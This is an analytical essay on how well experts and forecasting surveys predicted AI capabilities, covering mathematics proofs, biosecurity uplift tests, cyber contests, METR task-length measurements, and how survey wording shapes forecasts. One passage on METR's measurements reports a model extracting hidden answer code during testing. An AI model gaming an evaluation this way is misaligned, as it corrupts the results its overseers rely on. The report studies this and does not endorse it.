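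Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected an even longer wait. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2050 AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". Respondents also gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

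These two dates are hard to reconcile. Machines that were better than people at everything should solve one of the listed problems fairly soon, since human mathematicians solve such problems from time to time. Any particular problem might be too hard for anyone, but the question offered a long list and asked for only one solution. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the survey assigned the questions at random, so that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Perhaps respondents took "every task" to mean ordinary work and saw the Riemann hypothesis as something beyond it.

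In 2023 the researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants within ten years, at least 16 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. Their forecast for publishable theorems had also moved, from about 2060 to 2045. But their answers about theorems barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that time.

Before any of the 2026 proofs, the median Metaculus forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was December 2035. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was the strictest of the three questions, because it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Its 17 forecasters still gave a 26.5% chance before 2030, higher than the 20% that LEAP's experts gave to AI merely helping by about the same time.

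The strictest question had the earliest median date, and the loosest had the second earliest. If all the forecasters had agreed about the pace of AI, the loosest question would have had the earliest date and the strictest the latest. Either their views about AI differed enough to outweigh the differences in wording, or they paid little attention to the wording.

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day, which overshadowed the Navier–Stokes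 news, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

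| Forecast | What it required | Even chance by | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Almost certainly |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Routinely prove publishable theorems, and think of them too | About 2060 | Partly |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem "without more input from humans" | 2050 | Probably, by Navier–Stokes |
| Metaculus | Independent AI, and a peer-reviewed journal | 2035 | Not yet |
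| LEAP, 2025 | Solve or substantially assist | About 2037 | Yes, in September 2026 |

Both proofs clearly meet LEAP's criterion, and the first came ten months after Murphy and colleagues published the forecasts. The Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, but all three are based on the same event. They can also be calculated this soon only because the event happened.

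The Riemann proof does not meet the AI Impacts wording because it was a collaboration. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls steering the search, first through an easier version of the problem and then into one that allowed a pair of ideas to be combined, and says that Claude supplied a key step near the end. The Navier–Stokes proof comes much closer because AI agents did the searching, though some people would dispute even that. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Alpöge and Buckmaster, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea was part of the input, although the AI Impacts question bars only help given after the AI has received its task.

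A strict judge could therefore still mark the 2023 milestone as unmet. But the researchers were forecasting when a leading laboratory could meet it within a year of deciding to, and after September 2026 an answer anywhere near 2050 is very hard to defend. Their forecast, made only three years earlier, was probably about 24 years too late.

The journal requirement is another obstacle. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no journal could referee. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Navier–Stokes proof is more promising, but it is less than three months old, and mathematics journals often take longer than that to review a paper. The Metaculus question may therefore stay open for a year or more after AI acquired the ability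 it was about. Yudkowsky feared the same kind of delay from the Olympiad challenge's rule about public code.

Journal publication was a sensible safeguard in 2024, because people often announce incorrect proofs of famous problems. A Lean proof protects against mistakes in the reasoning better than most referees can. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts must still check that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, but that is a much smaller job. The two organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis within a day.

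The Putnam is the easier of the two 2016 milestones to judge. Its problems have known solutions, and a laboratory whose models find proofs of famous open problems could almost certainly match the best undergraduates, which makes the 2050 date at least 24 years too late. The other milestone, as Grace and colleagues worded it, required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", "including generating the theorems to prove". Results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem don't show whether AI can generate its own theorems to prove, since people posed both problems long ago.

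Some mathematicians think posing the right questions is the more important half of their work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by one of them, argues that proofs only confirm discoveries, and that the aim is to find significant truths and understand how they connect. Its example is polynomial equations, where mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Abel's original proof but Évariste Galois's ideas transformed algebra. By that standard, 17 million lines that nobody can follow are a long way from replacing mathematicians, and researchers who had finding and connecting such truths in mind when they answered "2060" have not yet been proved wrong.

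## AI capabilities that safety policies treat as dangerous

Several AI companies have published safety policies that depend on noticing dangerous capabilities in time, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers expected AI to need until 2050 to solve a famous mathematics problem, and their forecast was decades too late but did them no harm. A similar error about biological weapons would matter much more, because the companies would still be building their safeguards when the capability arrived.

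Each policy sets capability thresholds, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model that crosses one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers three areas. Its lower thresholds are roughly these:

| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Give people with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon |
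| Cyberattack | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious software flaws by itself |
| AI research | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security to stop anyone stealing the model.

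Companies rely partly on tests with definite scores to judge whether a model gives "real help" with a weapon, because nobody can determine this just by inspecting the model. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have cited its biology tests in their model documentation or risk frameworks. Companies also act before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

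### When to start building safeguards

Suppose safeguards against some capability take 18 months to build, and the median forecast puts the capability five years away. If a company starts building the safeguards in three and a half years, so that they are ready on the forecast date, there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives before they are ready, because the forecast is a median.

Starting earlier helps, but how much depends on the shape of the forecast. The table uses two curves, each with a median of five years. On the steady curve, the capability has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The other curve, shaped like the roboticist's laundry curve, puts little probability on the first year or two.

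| Work begins | Safeguards ready | Chance they are too late, steady curve | Chance they are too late, laundry curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | In 1.5 years | 18.8% | 2.6% |
| In 1 year | In 2.5 years | 29.3% | 11.5% |
| In 2 years | In 3.5 years | 38.4% | 25.8% |
| In 3.5 years | In 5 years | 50% | 50% |

To choose a row, the company needs to compare costs. Say that each year of having safeguards before they are needed costs $5 million, and that being caught without them costs $100 million (both figures are invented). Putting off the start by a year saves $5 million. It is a bad bargain if it raises the chance of being caught by more than

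$$\frac{\$5\ \text{million}}{\$100\ \text{million}} = 5\%$$

Starting today would protect the company only if the capability arrives at least 18 months from now. Waiting a year would push that to 30 months. The chance that the capability arrives between those dates is 10.5% on the steady curve and 8.9% on the laundry curve. Both are above the 5% threshold, so the company should start today. If being caught unprepared cost only $25 million, the threshold would be 20% and the company could wait a year.

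With the same figures, a forecast date that is too late costs the company more than one that is too early. A company that trusts the forecast spends $10 million on safeguards it does not yet need if the capability arrives two years after the forecast date, but loses $100 million if the capability arrives two years before it. The company could limit the damage by not releasing the model, but a competitor might release a similar one.

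The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If being caught unprepared could cost $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%, which would justify starting work at once on safeguards against almost anything. No company has the staff for that, and no forecaster can reliably tell 0.05% from 0.5%. Safeguards can also do harm that the example leaves out, such as when a filter refuses to answer a legitimate vaccine researcher. The company must still choose which dangers to prepare for first, so it needs each forecast to give the chance of early arrival as well as the median date.

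### When experts expected AI to match virologists

The best evidence on forecasts of dangerous biological capabilities is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

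The participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then repeated the estimate assuming, in turn, that AI had each of 13 hypothetical capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 virologists.

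The median participant expected AI to match the top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had virologists take the test for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team as of April 2025, within months of the survey, so the forecast was at least five years too late. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

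Matching the top team was harder than matching a typical virologist. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, matched the median virologist. AI had therefore probably passed the typical specialist before the experts answered the survey. If safeguards took 18 months, a company would have had to start on them by October 2023 to have them ready for o3.

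The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. The experts gave both figures before AI passed the test, so the 1.5% reflects how they expected to react rather than a revised estimate.

The two figures also limit how likely the experts can have thought an early pass was. Take one person who held both medians, and call the chance of a pass by early 2026 *q* and the risk without one *r*. The overall risk is a weighted average of the two cases:

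$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r$$

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 20%. A group's median answers need not be consistent with one another in this way, but the result agrees with the late dates that most of the experts gave.

The forecasters thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against prompts designed to bypass their safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

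### What novices managed in the laboratory

A few months after o3 matched the virologists, researchers tested whether models like it could help beginners do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. These included o3 and Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted Anthropic's precaution in May.

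Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to be significant. AI may still have helped a little. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded against 55% of those without it. They also got further through tasks they failed to finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

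The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had tripled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the improvement. Still, its results are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists.

Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

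The first panel underestimated AI, which passed the test much earlier than expected, while the second greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. Someone who had equated passing the test with danger, and expected both after 2030, would have been badly wrong about the test and possibly less wrong about the danger.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the second panel's 77 members answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

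### What a passed test shows

SecureBio, which helped write the virology test, says it is an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because virologists wrote the test questions in technical language, so each question already describes the problem well. A beginner whose cultured cells are dying may not know which details matter, or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

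A model that can't answer a well-posed question about a failed experiment is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through it, but a model that can answer may still be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Such tests are therefore better at showing that a model is safe to release than that it is dangerous. By the time o3 passed the virology test, companies could no longer use that test to show that such a model was safe, and they needed more expensive evidence.

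The experts in the first panel seem to have read too much into the test. They put the risk of an outbreak at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on it. The second panel gave a similar figure, 1.3%, if half the novices in a repeat of the trial completed the core tasks, which would be a much more alarming result. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and defined an outbreak slightly differently. But AI had already matched the top virologists on the test when the trial began, and about 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks.

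This result offers only limited reassurance. The trial tested beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model, so better instruction might have helped. The models are also well over a year old. Parry and colleagues' panel expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are low, but the panel had just learned that its earlier guesses were too high. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain.

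*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses test results to estimate deaths from attacks by lone individuals. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. According to the report, the calculation still needs better evidence. Repeating the novice trial with current models would supply some.

### Finding and patching security flaws

For cyberattack, the 2023 AI Impacts survey has a relevant forecast. Researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to find and patch a security flaw within ten years, or by 2033. It took about two. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that worked without human help. They found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and supplied 11 patches. On a steady curve that reaches 50% after ten years, the chance of success within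 two is

$$1 - 0.5^{2/10} \approx 13\%$$

so the researchers should have been surprised, but no more than they might expect to be on one question in eight.

Attacking a system and repairing it both start with finding a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The test can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, so forecasters will need a harder test to ask about the next threshold.

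### How long a task AI can finish

For automated AI research, the most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people took. A model's 80% task length is the human time at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is a measure of difficulty. A model with a task length of three hours often finishes a three-hour task in much less time.

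LEAP, the panel that forecast the Millennium Prize problems, answered questions about this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

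Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart, and extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. As with protein structures, the forecast depended on which past period the forecaster extended.

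METR updated its measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The working week is presumably at 50% success, the figure people usually quote. For 80%, applying the new doubling time to the figure from May gives

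$$3.1\ \text{hours} \times 2^{6.4/3.6} \approx 11\ \text{hours}$$

by late November. The technology writer Ramez Naam gets a higher figure by converting scores from another index of AI ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the best task length at 26.7 hours on 1 September, apparently also at 80% success. Neither number is a direct measurement, but both are at least three times what the experts expected by the end of the year.

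| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, best score on a set of hard coding problems | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Cotra, 50% task length at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week |
| LEAP experts, 80% task length at the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | Probably 11 hours or more |
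| LEAP experts, 80% task length of eight hours | Spring 2026 | 2030 | Probably already reached |

All four forecasts were too low or too late. The first row looks worst because AI reached the 2030 figure almost at once. But the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter points out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A score of 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

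Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the best of these forecasts because she gave a range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she put a 20% chance on a task length above about 40 hours. If the actual length is about a working week, it falls near the top of her range, and her forecast was much closer than its median alone suggests.

The measurements have become less certain. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden code containing the expected answer, and its measured task length depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Forecasting METR's figure therefore partly means predicting how METR will score its tests.

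### Long tasks and real research

As in biology, a high test score doesn't guarantee that a model can do the work well. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can check, but much of research is deciding what to try. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own office, and Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

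Naam makes the strongest version of this case, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam calculates that the higher of the test's two estimates, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work, which would make the real task length about 12 minutes. Using the higher estimate probably exaggerates the gap, but with the lower one, 11 hours, the ratio would still be about 55.

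However, AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it, because a researcher can hand over hundreds of twelve-minute tasks. Newsroom America describes a METR study from early November which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This speedup is closer than task length to what OpenAI's threshold for AI research describes, and forecasters could ask about it directly. The answer would be hard to check, though, because Anthropic had METR remove from the published version what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

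## Which question formats gave better forecasts

The forecasts for dangerous AI capabilities came from surveys that used different question formats, and wording alone can move an expert's answer by decades. It is harder to tell which format gives more accurate answers, because researchers have tested most formats on quantities such as prices and case counts, and rarely on threshold events.

### Years or probabilities

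The AI Impacts surveys give the best measure of the effect of question format, because the organisers randomly assigned people to the fixed-years or fixed-probabilities format. In 2023 each person kept the same format throughout. Grace and colleagues report that, on the question of when machines would outperform people at every task, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years in the fixed-years half. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Two surveys can therefore produce different forecasts about AI solely because they used different formats.

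A few extreme answers do not explain the gap. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, where the fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts of human-level AI by 57%.

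The effect also appears on narrower tasks. In 2016, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on AI writing a US Top 40 song within ten years, while the half given fixed years put the ten-year chance at 27.5% and did not reach 50% until year 20.

Levermore doubted that the effect was consistent. He checked ten of the 2016 tasks and found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. He seems to have wrongly counted speech transcription among the later ones. It had a 65% chance within ten years in the fixed-years format and 50% in the other, so the count should be four later, three the same and three earlier.

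But Levermore's ten tasks made the effect look weaker than it is. Linear interpolation between the published medians for all 32 tasks gives a lower ten-year probability in the fixed-years format for 23 tasks, the same for five and a higher one for four. A few exceptions are unsurprising, since each median comes from only about 20 people. The fixed-probabilities group had put nine of Levermore's ten tasks at exactly 50% within ten years, and the fixed-years group averaged 42% on tasks like those. The fixed-probabilities group put six other tasks at 90% within ten years, and the fixed-years group averaged 51% on those.

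Nobody has established why the formats produce different forecasts. Asking "how many years until" may suggest that the event is coming, whereas asking "how likely within ten years" makes it easy to answer with a probability near zero.

### Which format the outcomes favour

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was "no clear guidance" on which format was more accurate. A small test is now possible using the ten language, coding, games and robotics tasks whose ten-year forecasts ended in 2026. The table gives Brier scores, treating the forecast as 90% for any task whose 90% date had passed.

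| Tasks | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Five language and coding tasks | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Five games and robotics tasks | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| All ten | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| All ten, if a laboratory could have mastered StarCraft and Angry Birds | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The two formats did about equally well overall, and which one comes out slightly ahead depends on how two games are judged. The fixed-probabilities format mostly produced higher probabilities, which improved accuracy where AI advanced quickly and reduced it where robotics progressed slowly. Carefully judging all 32 tasks would be a better test, because the fixed-probabilities answers imply that about 18 would be feasible by mid-2026, while the fixed-years answers imply about 13.

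Evidence from outside AI slightly favours fixed years. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people estimate continuous quantities in both ways. Giving probabilities for fixed values, the equivalent of the fixed-years format, was slightly but consistently more accurate. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. However, the experiment did not involve threshold events, and the small advantage might not hold for dates decades away.

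By contrast, the fixed-probabilities format gave the more accurate guess in a later survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers when an AI with subjective experience would exist, and what they thought the typical researcher would answer. In the fixed-years format, the median guess was that colleagues would give a 50% chance by 2034, but they gave 25%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median guess for colleagues' 50% date was 2050, which was correct. However, people often choose round numbers like 50% and 2050 when they are unsure, so the second guess may have been right by luck. Both guesses were also about survey answers, not about when a technology would arrive.

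### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Another wording effect in the AI Impacts surveys is even larger. In 2023, one random group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Another random group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116.

In all three surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for every task. The two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because people do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation.

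Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, since a war or an economic collapse might delay automation. But the occupations forecast reaches only 20% in 2051, when the tasks forecast is already above 50%. For disruption to explain all of that, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevented automation by 2051 at

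$$1 - \frac{20\%}{50\%} = 60\%$$

or more, which seems implausibly high.

The other difference, which is probably more important, is that before answering about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This must have brought to mind the hardest cases, which make up much of the expected wait. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, so the step from 90% to 99% accounted for half the wait.

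A question's wording can greatly change the probability that respondents give for a distant event. In the 2016 survey, half the respondents were asked how likely events were within fixed numbers of years. Their median chance that machines could do all tasks within 20 years was 10%, but their median for all occupations was 0.01%, a thousandfold difference between two descriptions of almost the same event.

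The 2023 survey also estimated the date indirectly. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and Grace and colleagues extended that rate of progress. The median projection was 19 years. Direct questions gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations, so the projection is much closer to the answer for tasks. However, each projection covers only one research area, and the areas AI researchers already work on may be easier than the rest. Neither event has happened, so nobody can check either answer yet.

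### How the analysis changes the published date

A survey's headline date also depends on how analysts process the answers. The choice of curve hardly changes the group forecast, although gamma curves fit some people's answers very badly. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

How the analyst combines the curves matters more, and the published forecasts use the mean. Suppose four of five forecasters are certain that an event will happen by 2100 and the fifth says it never will. The mean never rises above 80%, while the median reaches 100% in 2100. Sceptics lower the mean in the real forecasts too, and for all occupations it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

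| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The second row is Adamczewski's recalculation, which gives 2110 where the published paper has 2116.)

He prefers the version in the last row. It uses the same answers but moves the headline date from 2047 to 2073, mainly because it gives the two questions equal weight. He has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 data, switching between the median and the mean hardly changed the 50% date, although the median gave a steeper curve.

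He combines the questions because readers otherwise choose one. Of 20 papers he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both. This selective reporting is a real problem, but the combined date of 2073 is a poor solution because it hides the researchers' contradiction. Someone making plans would learn more from 2047 and 2116 side by side. His other recommendation, to report two points on the curve (such as the 20% and 80% dates) instead of a single year, is easier to accept.

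The choice of average also matters when the probabilities are small, as they often are for disasters. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second expert's estimate drops tenfold to 0.1%, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters favour, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on the survey because many people's curves give probabilities of almost 0% or 100%, and a single one of those can determine the average. He compared all these methods by the dates they produce, not by their accuracy.

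### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts who give a range usually make it too narrow. In a survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the year's infections and deaths 75% of the time. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside those ranges, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* Members of the public did worse. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains half of the outcomes has to be made 1.7 times as wide to contain 75%.

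Overconfidence also affects forecasts of technology costs. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* describes it as a persistent problem and combines 16 studies in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power and three other energy technologies.

Both studies are about quantities, but forecasts of threshold events show signs of the same fault. A person who gives a 10% date and a 90% date is in effect giving a range that should contain the event 80% of the time. Within about a year of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, eight tasks had been achieved before their 10% dates. These misses probably shared a cause, the progress of language models. Still, a company that treats an expert's 10% date as the earliest plausible one is taking more risk than it thinks.

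### Several rounds and team discussion

*Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting new health technologies, cites research suggesting that the repeated rounds of a Delphi survey can improve accuracy. It also describes an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi surveys from the 1990s that covered technological developments. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves slightly lower, but the analysis did not measure accuracy.

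One would need to score experts' first and last answers to the same questions to find out whether repeated rounds of questioning improve forecasts of threshold events. On one such question in the RAND study, about a machine passing an IQ test, the last round made the experts' median less accurate.

Discussion has a better record on short-term political questions. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the questions generally resolved within a year and that the organisers chose ones with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. In the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, people who debated their forecasts in teams did better than people who worked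 alone, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*. The questions resemble capability thresholds more closely than case counts or energy costs do, because they concerned yes-or-no events that could be dated. But few concerned technology, and none concerned events decades away.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Each expert first gives ranges for a set of test quantities from the field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then calculates how likely a well-calibrated person would be to do as badly as that expert. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities and five of the true values fall outside. A well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts, so the expert gets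 almost no weight. The method also gives less weight to experts whose ranges are too wide to be informative.

An article in the magazine Resources reports that some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while other experts' ranges are reliable. It also reports that combining experts' ranges works better than combining their single best guesses, and that weighting the ranges by past performance works better still.

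This evidence is also about estimating quantities. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* treats that as a separate form of forecasting from giving the probability of an event, and an expert who is good at one could be poor at the other.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried something similar with threshold events. Two of the four test questions in their survey asked for the probability that level 4 cars would be available by the end of 2019 and level 5 cars by the end of 2021. But four yes-or-no questions are far too few to rank the experts. If an expert correctly gives each of four unrelated events a 70% chance, there is still about a one-in-three chance that two or fewer will happen. A useful test would need dozens of milestones that resolve within a year or two. AI now produces milestones quickly enough, but quantum computing probably does not.

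### Breaking the question into parts

Forecasters can also divide a difficult question into easier ones. Savage and colleagues (2021) proposed having technical specialists judge the technology and other experts judge policy, economics and public acceptance. In their pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on the non-technical factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate, but they are likely to be an improvement when most people's ranges are too narrow. The approach would have suited Christiano's 2016 forecast for driverless taxis. However, the pilot covered the future cost and performance of technologies, not whether they would cross a threshold.

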